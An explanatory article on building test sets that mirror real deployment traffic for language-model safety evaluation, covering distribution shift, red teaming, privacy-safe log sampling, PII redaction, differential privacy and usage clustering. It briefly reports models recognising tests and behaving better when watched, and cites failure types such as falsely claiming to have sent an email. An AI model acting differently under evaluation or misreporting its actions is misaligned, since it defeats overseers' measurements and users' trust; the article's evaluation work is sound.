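# Building test distributions from real deployment traffic and simulated users

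## What a deployment-like test set is for

Before releasing a new language model, developers test it for unwanted behaviour by giving it a set of inputs and counting the bad responses. In a deployment-like test set, the inputs resemble those the model will receive once people use it, both in content and in how often each kind appears. Developers build these sets from records of real conversations, simulated conversations or both, and use them to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release.

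The inputs matter because a model misbehaves at different rates on different inputs. A model may invent a citation in one reply out of fifty when lawyers ask for case law, and almost never when cooks ask for recipes, so its overall rate depends on how many requests come from each group. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of input will reach a model once it is in use. The test distribution is how often each kind appears in a test set, and any difference between the two is called distribution shift.

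*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how misleading a test can be when its distribution, Q, differs from the deployment distribution, P. The test measures the model's failure rate on Q, while the developer wants the rate on P. Suppose the model fails on every input in one region and on no others, Q almost never draws from that region, and nearly all real use falls inside it. The test comes back clean, but the model fails nearly all the time in deployment. Extra prompts from Q barely help, since they mostly make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Without an assumption linking Q to P, a clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Real cases are milder, but the same logic applies, and building a deployment-like test set is a way to make the linking assumption believable.

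### Estimating and searching

A safety test can be used to estimate what share of a model's replies in ordinary use will be bad, or to search for the worst reply that anyone, trying hard, could get out of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pre-release tests as a mixture that serves both goals, and argue that these tests are better for searching than for estimating.

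An estimate produces a failure rate, the share of responses or runs that show a given unwanted behaviour. A run is one attempt by a model at a task with many steps. Because these rates are small, researchers often state them per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one message from the assistant. Even a rate of 30 per 100,000, or 0.03%, would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service with ten million assistant turns daily.

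Searching for failures is usually called red teaming, in which people or other models play the attacker. Its results mean something different from failure rates on a deployment-like test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's published report of the model's safety results, includes a test in which the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all n. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would get through 1% of the time with one attempt and about 63% of the time with a hundred. This rate depends on how persistent the attacker is, not on how common such attackers are among users.

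Testers also could not easily add adversarial inputs themselves. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) argues that nobody is likely to sample directly from a truly adversarial distribution, because attacks that testers could anticipate so easily would hardly be adversarial. Similarly, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) uses one model to write test inputs for another. Some of its methods produce varied inputs, which are useful for coverage, and others produce difficult ones, which are useful for imitating a hostile user.

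Deployment-like test sets are for estimating how often a model fails in deployment, whereas a search looks for failures deliberately. The two overlap because, as Kaur points out, deployment mixes deliberate attacks with ordinary use, so a faithful sample will include some attackers, though perhaps very few and not the most skilled. Sampling also becomes inadequate when failures are very rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a random sample of one million would miss about 90% of the time. A developer can estimate somewhat rarer failures by stratified sampling, which means drawing more of the risky-looking conversations than their share warrants and then weighting the results to correct for this. The weighting requires the true shares, which a set of hard prompts does not contain. Beyond some level of rarity,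 developers have to search for failures directly.

### How the two kinds of set can disagree

As an invented example, suppose we are testing for cases where an assistant claims to have sent an email that it never sent. The email tool is broken in hard requests and works in ordinary ones. Two models behave as follows.

| | Share of real turns | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
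| Ordinary requests | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| All requests, per 100,000 turns | | about 30 | about 60 |

On a test set of hard requests, model B fails half as often as model A. In 100,000 real turns, however, model B fails twice as often overall. It fails about 60 times (10 on hard requests and 50 on ordinary ones), while model A fails about 30 times (20 on hard requests and 10 on ordinary ones).

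Both tests are correct. The hard set ranks the models correctly for someone who expects the email tool to break constantly. But the ranking depends on the proportion of hard requests in traffic, which the hard set leaves out, and model B becomes the better choice once that proportion exceeds about 0.4%. A representative set reflects the proportion, but at these failure rates it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. In a random sample of 500 turns, model A would produce 0.15 failures on average and model B 0.3, so most such samples would contain no failure from either.

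A forecast can be scored by its multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. If a test had predicted 30 failures per 100,000 turns for model B in the example, the error would be a factor of two, written 2× whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Some developers now publish both kinds of figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one set of results for "Challenging Prompts", which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, and another for "Representative Prompts", drawn from recent conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging set do not represent average traffic. It presents the representative figures as estimates of how common each failure will be, but cautions that the method is still experimental and sometimes biased.

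### Three faults of hand-built sets

Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of forecasting behaviour in deployment from test sets that people write by hand or select for difficulty: the sets miss uses that nobody thought of, they distort the proportions of real use, and models can recognise them as tests.

The gaps arise because people write tests for the problems they already have in mind. A tester who worries about drug synthesis writes prompts about drug synthesis. No tester may think to paste in a forty-page lease, ask for a summary to use against a landlord, and check whether the model has made up a clause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance, and recommends sampling from genuine conversations between users and chatbots. A random sample includes unforeseen uses in proportion to their frequency,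 so coverage (the share of real traffic that falls in groups of similar conversations the test set also contains) depends largely on sample size. Someone still has to set up the testing software to look for the failure, though. Otherwise, it can report no invented lease clauses even when the sample contains a hundred.

Distorted proportions do harm even when the test set covers every use, as the email example shows. They also bias comparisons between old and new models. If testers collect prompts that the old model failed, a new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, will tend to score better. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card. It expects earlier models to do worse on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) because the attackers wrote those prompts against earlier models. Difficulty also changes over time. When models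 come close to a perfect score, developers replace the set with a harder one, as OpenAI did with its earlier standard tests, and scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

The third weakness is evaluation awareness, in which a model judges, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. An exam-style question or an implausibly neat scenario can reveal a test, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Selecting difficult cases pushes the measured rate up, but nobody knows the size of either error, so evaluators can't assume that the two cancel.

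A test set may have only some of these three faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that many of the company's traditional tests use prompts from real traffic, which give models fewer cues that they are being tested. But OpenAI picked those prompts for their difficulty, so the tests still distort the proportions found in real traffic.

### The parts of a test distribution

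A deployed model's input includes more than the question a user types, and a test input can match deployment in some parts and differ in others.

The most visible part of a deployment-like test input is the user's message. Testers tend to write complete, single-purpose requests, whereas real users paste in half a document, change language midway or write "no, the other one". The second part is the conversation so far, without which that last message makes no sense. A test set of isolated questions may match real users' opening messages perfectly and still contain nothing like the thirtieth turn of a long argument. A prefix is a conversation cut off immediately after one of the user's messages. Replay means giving a recorded prefix to a candidate model, the unreleased model under test, and recording its own next response. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation.

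The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before anything the user writes. Two products with identical users can have different failure rates because their system prompts differ. OpenAI ran the deception tests in the Astra card without the standard developer prompt that its own products carry, which is partly meant to prevent deception. This is a sensible way to examine the bare model, but the resulting rate does not apply to the product, even if every user message in the test came from real traffic. Filters around the model cause the same problem. OpenAI expects lower rates than the representative figures in the GPT-5.5 card in production, where further safeguards act on the model's output.

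Many models also call tools to search the web, read a mailbox or run code. A model that works through a task this way is an agent, and its inputs include every result the tools return. Those results depend on the state of the world when the tool is called. A request to tidy up a folder is harmless if the folder holds duplicates, but the same request is dangerous if it holds the only copy of a thesis. Recorded messages do not preserve this state, and the folder has changed by the time of the test.

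The last part is the grader, the model or rule that labels a response as showing a given behaviour or not. It belongs to the measurement rather than the input, but it can shift a failure rate as much as any input can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and notes that one task can have several. A stricter grader produces a higher failure rate from the same responses. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a poor score for hateful content to translation requests, which its policies allow. Grader errors matter most when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one ordinary reply in 2,000 would barely change the measured rate on a hard set where models fail 10% of the time. In the email example, it would add about 50 false failures per 100,000 turns, more than model A's true total of 30.

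For this reason, Williams and colleagues freeze the grader before release and apply the same one to real traffic afterwards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* calls for an exact record of system prompts, grader versions and scoring rules, since small wording changes may alter the verdicts.

The unit of counting needs the same care. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, for which testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported how many prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response from that count, and the rate per response is what users would experience. Similarly, if each conversation has ten assistant turns, 30 failures per 100,000 turns can mean that up to 300 in 100,000 conversations contain a failure.

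### Where the inputs come from

The closest source is production traffic, the conversations and agent runs that real users have with a deployed model. Private logs of this traffic preserve the real mix of requests, including messy ones and long conversations, and can be as recent as a few weeks old. Only the developer holds them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. They also contain private material, such as people's medical worries, employers' names and unfinished novels. The developer therefore has to de-identify the logs by removing account links and personal details, and has to exclude users who have not allowed this use. The remaining logs cover only part of the traffic, and they record how people used the previous model, so they don't show how people will use abilities that only the candidate model has.

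Public conversation datasets let anyone use the method. The often-used WildChat dataset holds conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts. An outside auditor can replay the same prefixes with models from several companies and compare the results. However, WildChat's users are self-selected, and they were talking to models that are now several generations old. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and ranks building one above enlarging the existing benchmarks.

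Simulation supplies responses to the candidate model's output, which logs don't contain. A simulated user is a language model that a developer has instructed or trained to write the user's side of a conversation. Because it responds to what the candidate has just written, the conversation can diverge from the logged one, whereas a prefix keeps the earlier turns as they were with the old model. A tool simulator is a language model that writes the result a tool call would have returned. It also makes testing safer because, as Williams and colleagues observe, an unreleased agent with access to live systems could leak data or cause damage while being tested for those risks.

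A simulator that works without real records poses little privacy risk, but its conversations can't be assumed to match the proportions of real traffic. A simulated user's questions depend on its instructions and training, and developers can design it either to imitate ordinary users or to provoke failures. The simulated users in OpenAI's mental-health tests, for instance, are adversarial by design, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Testers need some real conversations to check whether simulated users resemble real ones. Real logs and simulation can also be combined. To test coding agents, Williams and colleagues take the prefixes from real logs and use a simulator to supply the tool results.

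## Sampling production conversations under privacy constraints

To draw a test set from its own logs, a developer has to decide which conversations are eligible, what counts as one draw, how to remove personal details, who may read what remains, and what to publish. Developers make most of these decisions to protect users, but nearly all of them also change the measured failure rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

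### Which traffic is eligible

Law and contracts limit which conversations a developer can sample. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes, may not use it for incompatible ones, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require. A conversation with the account name removed is still personal data if someone could reasonably use extra information, such as a table of account codes in another database, to link it back to a person. Retention periods limit how far back a sample can reach, so a developer that deletes its logs after thirty days can't build a test set covering a whole year. Contracts with business customers can be stricter than the law and rule out any use of their conversations beyond running the service.

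Users' choices also limit which conversations can be sampled. For its deployment simulations of ChatGPT, OpenAI analysed only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, in line with its privacy policy. WildChat's users gave broader consent by agreeing to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues also excluded from the main study Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic through the API (the interface on which other companies build products) and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They dropped every conversation with a file attachment because their processing pipeline could not handle them. The remaining sample was ordinary consumer chat. A tenant's forty-page lease would appear in it only if she pasted the text into the chat instead of uploading the file. The team's separate study of coding agents used about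 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees, drawn uniformly from the runs for which the full state of the code was available.

Suppose a developer has to exclude 30% of its traffic, and the 70% it can sample fails on 10 of every 100,000 turns. The overall failure rate also depends on how often the excluded traffic fails, which the developer cannot measure from the sample.

| Failure rate of the excluded 30%, compared with the sampled part | Overall rate per 100,000 turns |
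|---|---|
| No failures at all | 7 |
| The same | 10 |
| Five times as high | 22 |
| Twenty times as high | 67 |

The sampled 70% does not rule out any of these rows, and a check after release does not either if the developer filters the new traffic the same way. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their production estimates as most representative of the filtered slice.

People may open a temporary chat because the subject is delicate, and products built on the API bring their own system prompts, so the excluded traffic probably differs from the sampled traffic. To narrow the range, the developer needs some evidence from the excluded traffic. If a contract allows automated safety checks, for instance, the developer could run its grader on the customer's conversations where they are stored and export only a count. Otherwise, it can report the rate for the sampled slice and state what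 share of all traffic that slice makes up.

The pool can also change between the forecast and the check. Williams and colleagues include privacy updates among the events that could change which data is available for replay. If a new privacy setting leads many cautious users to opt out, the measured rate may change even though the model behaves as before.

### Turns, conversations or users

Once the pool is fixed, the developer has to choose what to draw from it. Suppose a service has 100 users, of whom 90 take two turns each and 10 take 82 each. The light users encounter failures more often, perhaps because they are new to the product and phrase their requests badly.

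| | 90 light users | 10 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per user | 2 | 82 |
| Turns in total | 180 | 820 |
| Failure rate per turn | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a user meets at least one failure | about 2% | about 8% |

Sampling by turn draws 82% of the sample from 10% of the users and gives a failure rate of 0.26%. Averaging each user's own rate gives 0.91%, three and a half times as high. If failures are independent, about 2.6% of users encounter at least one. Heavy users are more likely to encounter one than light users because they take so many more turns.

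The failure rate per turn is the right figure for predicting how many failures the whole service will produce in a day. For a new user's first afternoon, the failure rate averaged over users is a much better estimate.

Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from eligible user turns and took the prefix ending at each one. A forty-turn conversation is therefore twenty times as likely to supply a prefix as a two-turn one, and long histories appear in the sample as often as they do in use. For WildChat, they drew 100,000 conversations at random and regenerated the last reply in each. This method gives short and long conversations equal weight and tests only endings. Endings may be unusual, because people stop when they have what they wanted or have given up. The two kinds of estimate therefore use slightly different units, which could explain some of the gap between them that might otherwise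 be attributed to WildChat's age.

Turns from one person also tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks for the same broken spreadsheet formula all week may supply ten failures with the same cause. Error bars that treat every turn as independent will therefore be too narrow. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per user in the sample and ρ is how strongly failures correlate within a user. With 82 turns per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 5, so each user's turns carry about as much information as 16 turns from separate people.

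One remedy is to cap the number of turns taken from each person. With a cap of ten, the heavy users in the example contribute 100 turns instead of 820, and each of those turns must be weighted by 8.2 to recover the rate per turn. Capping requires knowing which turns belong to the same person, so the developer has to draw the sample before deleting the links to accounts, or replace each account ID with a random code. If the developer keeps the key to those codes, it can later remove the conversations of anyone who withdraws permission, but the data is easy to link back to people for as long as the key exists.

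Sample size limits how rare a behaviour the test can measure. Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 conversations for each of three earlier models, from periods of roughly four to fourteen weeks. In these experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain no examples 37% of the time.

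### Removing identifiers from the text

Account numbers and login details are easy to delete because the system stores them in separate fields. The conversation text is harder to clean because users type in their own names and other people's. Engineers have three main ways of removing such personally identifiable information (PII).

The oldest way to find personal data is pattern matching. A program looks for strings with a known shape, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, and may require a nearby word like "card" before it acts. This works very well on rigid formats. In *GLiNER Guard*'s (2026) tests, rules achieved F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, of 100% on e-mail addresses and 95.5% on bank cards. But names have no special shape, and some, like "Will" and "Rose", are also ordinary words. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, therefore combines patterns with trained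 recognisers and checks the nearby words, as *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes.

A trained detector learns from labelled examples and uses the surrounding text to classify each word. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, processes a text in one pass and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "nothing private". The other 32 cover eight categories: people, addresses, e-mails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of an item, or as a single-token item. A second step selects the most plausible valid sequence of labels, so that "Ben Morgan" is marked as one name instead of two fragments. Developers can adjust this step to remove more text and miss less, or the reverse. However, no category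 covers illnesses, religions or employers.

Finally, a language model can rewrite the text, replacing real names with invented ones. The result reads naturally, but any real name left in by mistake is hard to tell from the invented ones. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes that Presidio can insert placeholders or codes but can't supply consistent, realistic substitutes. Earlier systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for this, which meant sending the private text off the device and paying for each request. When a separate detector first marks what to replace, as in the 2026 paper, anything the detector misses stays in the rewritten text.

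### How much the tools miss

The most important number for privacy is recall, the share of real identifiers that a tool finds. When OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, it reported 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark.

Outside tests have produced lower figures. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model without further training on 32 benchmarks and found recall of 0.70 to 0.85 on most of the sets built for PII, but only 0.49 on English financial text, where it caught account numbers in standard formats but missed details within sentences, such as an employer's name. It did best on e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and worst on personal names and postal addresses. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and reported separate figures for highly sensitive details, including health, religion,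 criminal offences and dates of birth. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio and several language models on tutoring sessions.

| Tool | Tested on | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | 0.98 | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Customer support, English | 0.84 | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Medical questions | 0.82 | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Financial text, English | 0.49 | Uppala |
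| Privacy Filter | Highly sensitive details, 25 languages | 0.57 | Vats and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive details, 25 languages | 0.77 | Vats and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Highly sensitive details, 25 languages | 0.74 | Vats and colleagues |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive details, 25 languages | 0.07 | Vats and colleagues |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 0.75 to 0.78 | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |

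Part of the spread comes from the scoring. Uppala required Privacy Filter to mark exactly the right characters, so a filter that hides a house number and street name but leaves the word "Street" gets no credit. When Vats and colleagues scored the same outputs under two rules, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.51 if any overlap counted and 0.17 if only exact matches did. For a developer worried about leaks, the looser rule usually gives a better measure of how much private information the filter hides, although it also gives full credit for hiding a first name and leaving the surname.

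The labels in PII benchmarks are unreliable too. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel two benchmarks using detailed written definitions. In five categories of one benchmark, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive in either set of labels were positive only in the original set. One was a sentence reminding someone to bring their "YV9022888", which the benchmark counted as a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When two other language models judged a sample of these disagreements, they agreed with the new labels in roughly 70% of cases. Many labels therefore remain debatable, and a tool's measured recall can change noticeably with the choice of labels.

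Most of these benchmarks consist of synthetic text in which identifiers are far more common than in ordinary chat. Hsu and Berlin therefore set their detectors' thresholds using 100,000 real WildChat conversations, to keep false alarms rare in realistic traffic. A developer should similarly measure recall on a hand-labelled sample of its own logs, and can use the same labels for training. OpenAI reports that a small amount of fine-tuning raised Privacy Filter's F1 on one specialised task from 54% to 96%. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older and more general model, overtook the untuned filter after training on 500 to 1,000 labelled English examples. But Uppala counted any overlap as a hit for XLM-RoBERTa, so the scoring may explain some of its lead. Hand-labelling also reduces privacy, because someone has to read the raw conversations.

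Even a tool with good recall misses many identifiers in a dataset this large. If one in ten of 700,000 conversations contains three identifiers, and the tool misses each one independently, about 27,000 conversations would still contain at least one identifier at 85% recall, and about 4,100 would at 98%.

Redaction tools also remove text that isn't personal. In the maths tutoring data, only about a quarter of what Presidio flagged was personal, and much of the rest was mathematics. A test input that asks the candidate model to multiply one blank by another can't test how the model handles the original problem. The model may ask for the numbers or invent some, and the grader may record a failure that the redaction caused. The model might also infer from the placeholders that it isn't talking to a real user, which would bring back some of the evaluation awareness that using real traffic is meant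 to avoid.

A more selective tool would keep the details that a request needs and remove the rest. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) reports that models detect basic identifiers adequately but are much worse at telling which ones matter to the user's question, especially when several people appear in the text.

### Why a conversation can identify someone without a name

A conversation can identify its user even after every name is removed. A user might mention in her first message that she is a vet, in her ninth that she lives in a particular town of 20,000 people, and in her twentieth that she has just had twins. The town may have five vets, and probably only one with newborn twins. Anyone who knows the town could then link the rest of the conversation to her, including whatever she wrote about her marriage.

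A detector that examines messages one at a time can miss details that identify a person only when combined. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues via Entity-Aware Evidence Accumulation* (2026), a preprint, criticizes existing tools for this and proposes keeping a running record of what each speaker has revealed. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find private disclosures in 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared, and to score the risk they posed. A developer could run a similar check before adding a conversation to a test set. But dropping the risky conversations further narrows the sample by removing long, personal ones, where failures such as encouraging emotional dependence seem most likely to occur.

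OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own privacy work, but in the filter's model card OpenAI (2026) warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends using it as one layer among several. OpenAI also expects the filter to miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. The people whose details remain after filtering will therefore tend to be those poorly represented in the filter's training data.

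### Who reads the sample and what leaves the building

Some identifiers will survive filtering, so the remaining text still needs protection. The detector should run where the logs are stored, and OpenAI made Privacy Filter small enough to run locally so that unfiltered text does not have to be sent to another server. Models can then do most of the reading. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking label the responses, and they report only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons. People will probably still have to read some conversations to check the models' labels, but a developer can limit this to a few people and record what they open.

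When a developer publishes only aggregates, outsiders can't examine the examples behind a surprising result, so they have to trust the grader as well as the developer.

Aggregates can reveal something about individuals too. If a developer reports 31 self-harm failures in a small region one month, then corrects the figure to 30 after one user withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew learns something very private about that person. Developers often withhold figures for small groups, as they do for small clusters of conversations. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead.

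The guarantee compares two datasets that are identical except that one contains Ana's data and the other doesn't. A procedure that publishes something from the data satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, with Ana) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without Ana) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values protect Ana better. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. Setting δ aside, Ana's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, 20 times when it is 3, and about 400 times when it is 6. Someone who thought it a coin toss whether Ana was in the dataset could end up at most 73% sure at ε = 1, 95% sure at ε = 3 and 99.8% sure at ε = 6. These are worst cases, but at the larger values the guarantee alone promises little.

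A failure count can stay accurate under strong privacy protection. The developer adds random noise whose scale is the most failures one person can contribute, divided by ε. If each user contributes at most one turn and ε is 1, the noise usually changes the count by less than two, a small error in a count of 30. If a single user can contribute 82 failures, the noise is 82 times larger and usually exceeds the count itself. Capping turns per user therefore helps privacy as well as precision.

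### Synthetic conversations under a privacy budget

Text is much harder to publish safely than a count. One solution is to publish artificial conversations instead, written by a language model to resemble the real ones as a group while revealing almost nothing about any single one. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that anyone can reuse such a dataset for further tasks with no additional loss of privacy. A developer could give it to an outside auditor or replay it with every new candidate model.

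*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the methods into private fine-tuning and private prediction. In private fine-tuning, the developer trains a generator on the real conversations but limits how much it can learn from each one. At every training step, the developer computes how each conversation would change the generator, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The trained generator then writes new conversations.

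Private prediction doesn't change the model. The developer divides the real texts into separate groups, shows each group to the model, and asks for the next word of a new text. The developer then combines the groups' predictions under a privacy mechanism, picks a word, and repeats. *InvisibleInk* (2025) generates one synthetic text from each group. Because no real text belongs to two groups, making more synthetic texts from new groups doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But each additional word in a text draws on the private data again, so long conversations and agent runs need a larger privacy budget or more noise.

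Matching the proportions of real use takes an extra step. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) demonstrates one using requests that people had sent to chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The method first fine-tunes a generator privately and uses it to write a million synthetic requests. It sorts these into groups by meaning, counts how many real requests most resemble each group, and adds noise to the counts. It then draws a final set from the million in proportion to the noisy counts, which corrects the balance if the generator wrote, for example, too many poems and too few tax questions. The fine-tuning and counting together used a privacy budget of about 3 in one version and about 6 in another.

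The privacy guarantee covers only the steps that use the privacy budget. If the generator was pretrained on the same conversations, it could still repeat them. The Chatbot Arena experiment avoided this by starting from LLaMA, whose training data predates the collected requests. A developer that trains its models on users' chats would likewise need to generate its synthetic set with a model that wasn't trained on the conversations being sampled.

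If the privacy guarantee covers one conversation at a time, someone with 82 conversations in the data has much weaker protection, because a budget of 1 per conversation can add up to as much as 82 for that person. To protect users, the developer has to treat each user's whole history as one item or cap how much each user contributes.

### How closely synthetic text matches real traffic

Researchers usually judge synthetic text by how closely the whole collection resembles the real one. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) did this for medical abstracts with several measures, including word frequency and variety of phrasing. It also used MAUVE, which compares a language model's representations of the two collections. The MAUVE score falls when synthetic texts are unlike any real ones, and also when the synthetic set lacks some kinds of real text. *ACTG-ARL* first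 learns the attributes of the texts and then generates text to match them. It reports improving on earlier work by 20% in MAUVE and by 50% in matching how common each attribute is. Gains this large suggest that the older methods left a lot of room for improvement, but a relative gain doesn't show how far the synthetic text still is from real text.

*DP-RFT* (2026) comes closer to a safety test because its private data is WildChat conversations. It trains a generator by reinforcement learning under several privacy budgets and compares it with Aug-PE, an existing method. At every budget, DP-RFT's conversations shared more words with the real ones, and their turn lengths were a closer match overall. But Aug-PE's texts may have been more varied, and they better reproduced the pattern of short user messages followed by long replies. A test set needs all of these qualities, because even thousands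 of convincing conversations would misstate the overall failure rate if they were variations on the same few requests.

Rare conversations are represented least well because the privacy guarantee requires the output to be nearly the same with or without any one person's conversations. A topic that only one person raised therefore can't show up clearly. In private fine-tuning, a pattern repeated across thousands of conversations stands out from the noise, but one that appears once does not. Likewise, if the noise in the voting step typically shifts a group's count by ten, a group with 3,000 votes keeps nearly the same share, but one with three votes looks much like an empty group.

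Losing a few unusual conversations matters more in safety tests than for many other purposes, because failures can be concentrated in those conversations. Model A in the email example fails about 30 times per 100,000 turns, and 20 of those failures come from the hard requests. A synthetic set that reproduces everything except the hard requests would differ from real traffic by one turn in a thousand, probably too little to show up in a measure of overall resemblance. But the model's failure rate on that set would be about 10 per 100,000, a third of the true figure.

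## Clustering usage to find what the test set misses

To find which real requests a test set lacks, a developer needs an overview of what people do with the model. A large service receives millions of messages a day, too many for people to read, so developers use software to group conversations by similar topic or task. They then check which of these groups, called clusters, have no examples in the test set.

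Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented software of this kind, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model reads each one and records its facets, which are attributes such as the user's request, the language, and how worrying the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns. For facets written as sentences, the prompt includes an instruction to leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. In an example from WildChat, a user asked in broken English how to make a training script use less of the GPU. The summary was a clear sentence about reducing GPU use when fine-tuning a language model.

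An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. Embedding the summary instead of the raw conversation puts a rambling and a terse request for the same thing close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the summaries into k clusters, where k is chosen by an analyst. It places k centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change.

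A larger model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations, then uses a model to remove any whose description contains private information. The model also groups the clusters into broader and broader categories until there are a few dozen at the top level. The graphics-chip question was placed under technical guidance on language models, then under machine learning, and then under a broad category for explaining concepts and solving problems. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

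### How far to trust the clusters

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand. Of 200 conversation summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations that covered several topics. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

They then tested the whole process on invented conversations whose topics they knew. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, across 20 broad categories. Clio built its own small clusters from these and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's tendency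 to avoid writing or discussing such material and partly to overlap between the categories.

Both figures probably overstate how well the method works for building test sets. A conversation placed in the wrong small cluster can still count as correct if that cluster belongs to the right broad category, but testers need the small clusters. The invented conversations also came from a tidy list of subjects, unlike real ones. Accuracy was lower on harmful subjects, which matter most in a safety test.

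For the privacy audit, a model rated text from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (entirely general). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the summary step, the figure was about 1.5%, and no finished cluster description scored 3 or below. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. This is good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private details by accident, but the audit didn't include deliberate attempts to make it leak them.

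Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of Claude usage. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) identifies them as a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic has also published a privacy-preserving analysis of coding agents, covering about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

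### From clusters to a test set

To compare a test set with the traffic, the developer runs every test item through the same summary prompt and embedding model, then assigns it to the nearest existing centre. The centres have to stay fixed, because clustering the test items afresh would draw different boundaries. Suppose an invented test set of 1,000 items gives this result:

| Cluster | Share of traffic | Test items |
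|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | 40% | 600 |
| Drafting e-mails | 30% | 300 |
| Homework help | 18% | 100 |
| Reading legal documents | 9% | 0 |
| Medication questions | 3% | 0 |

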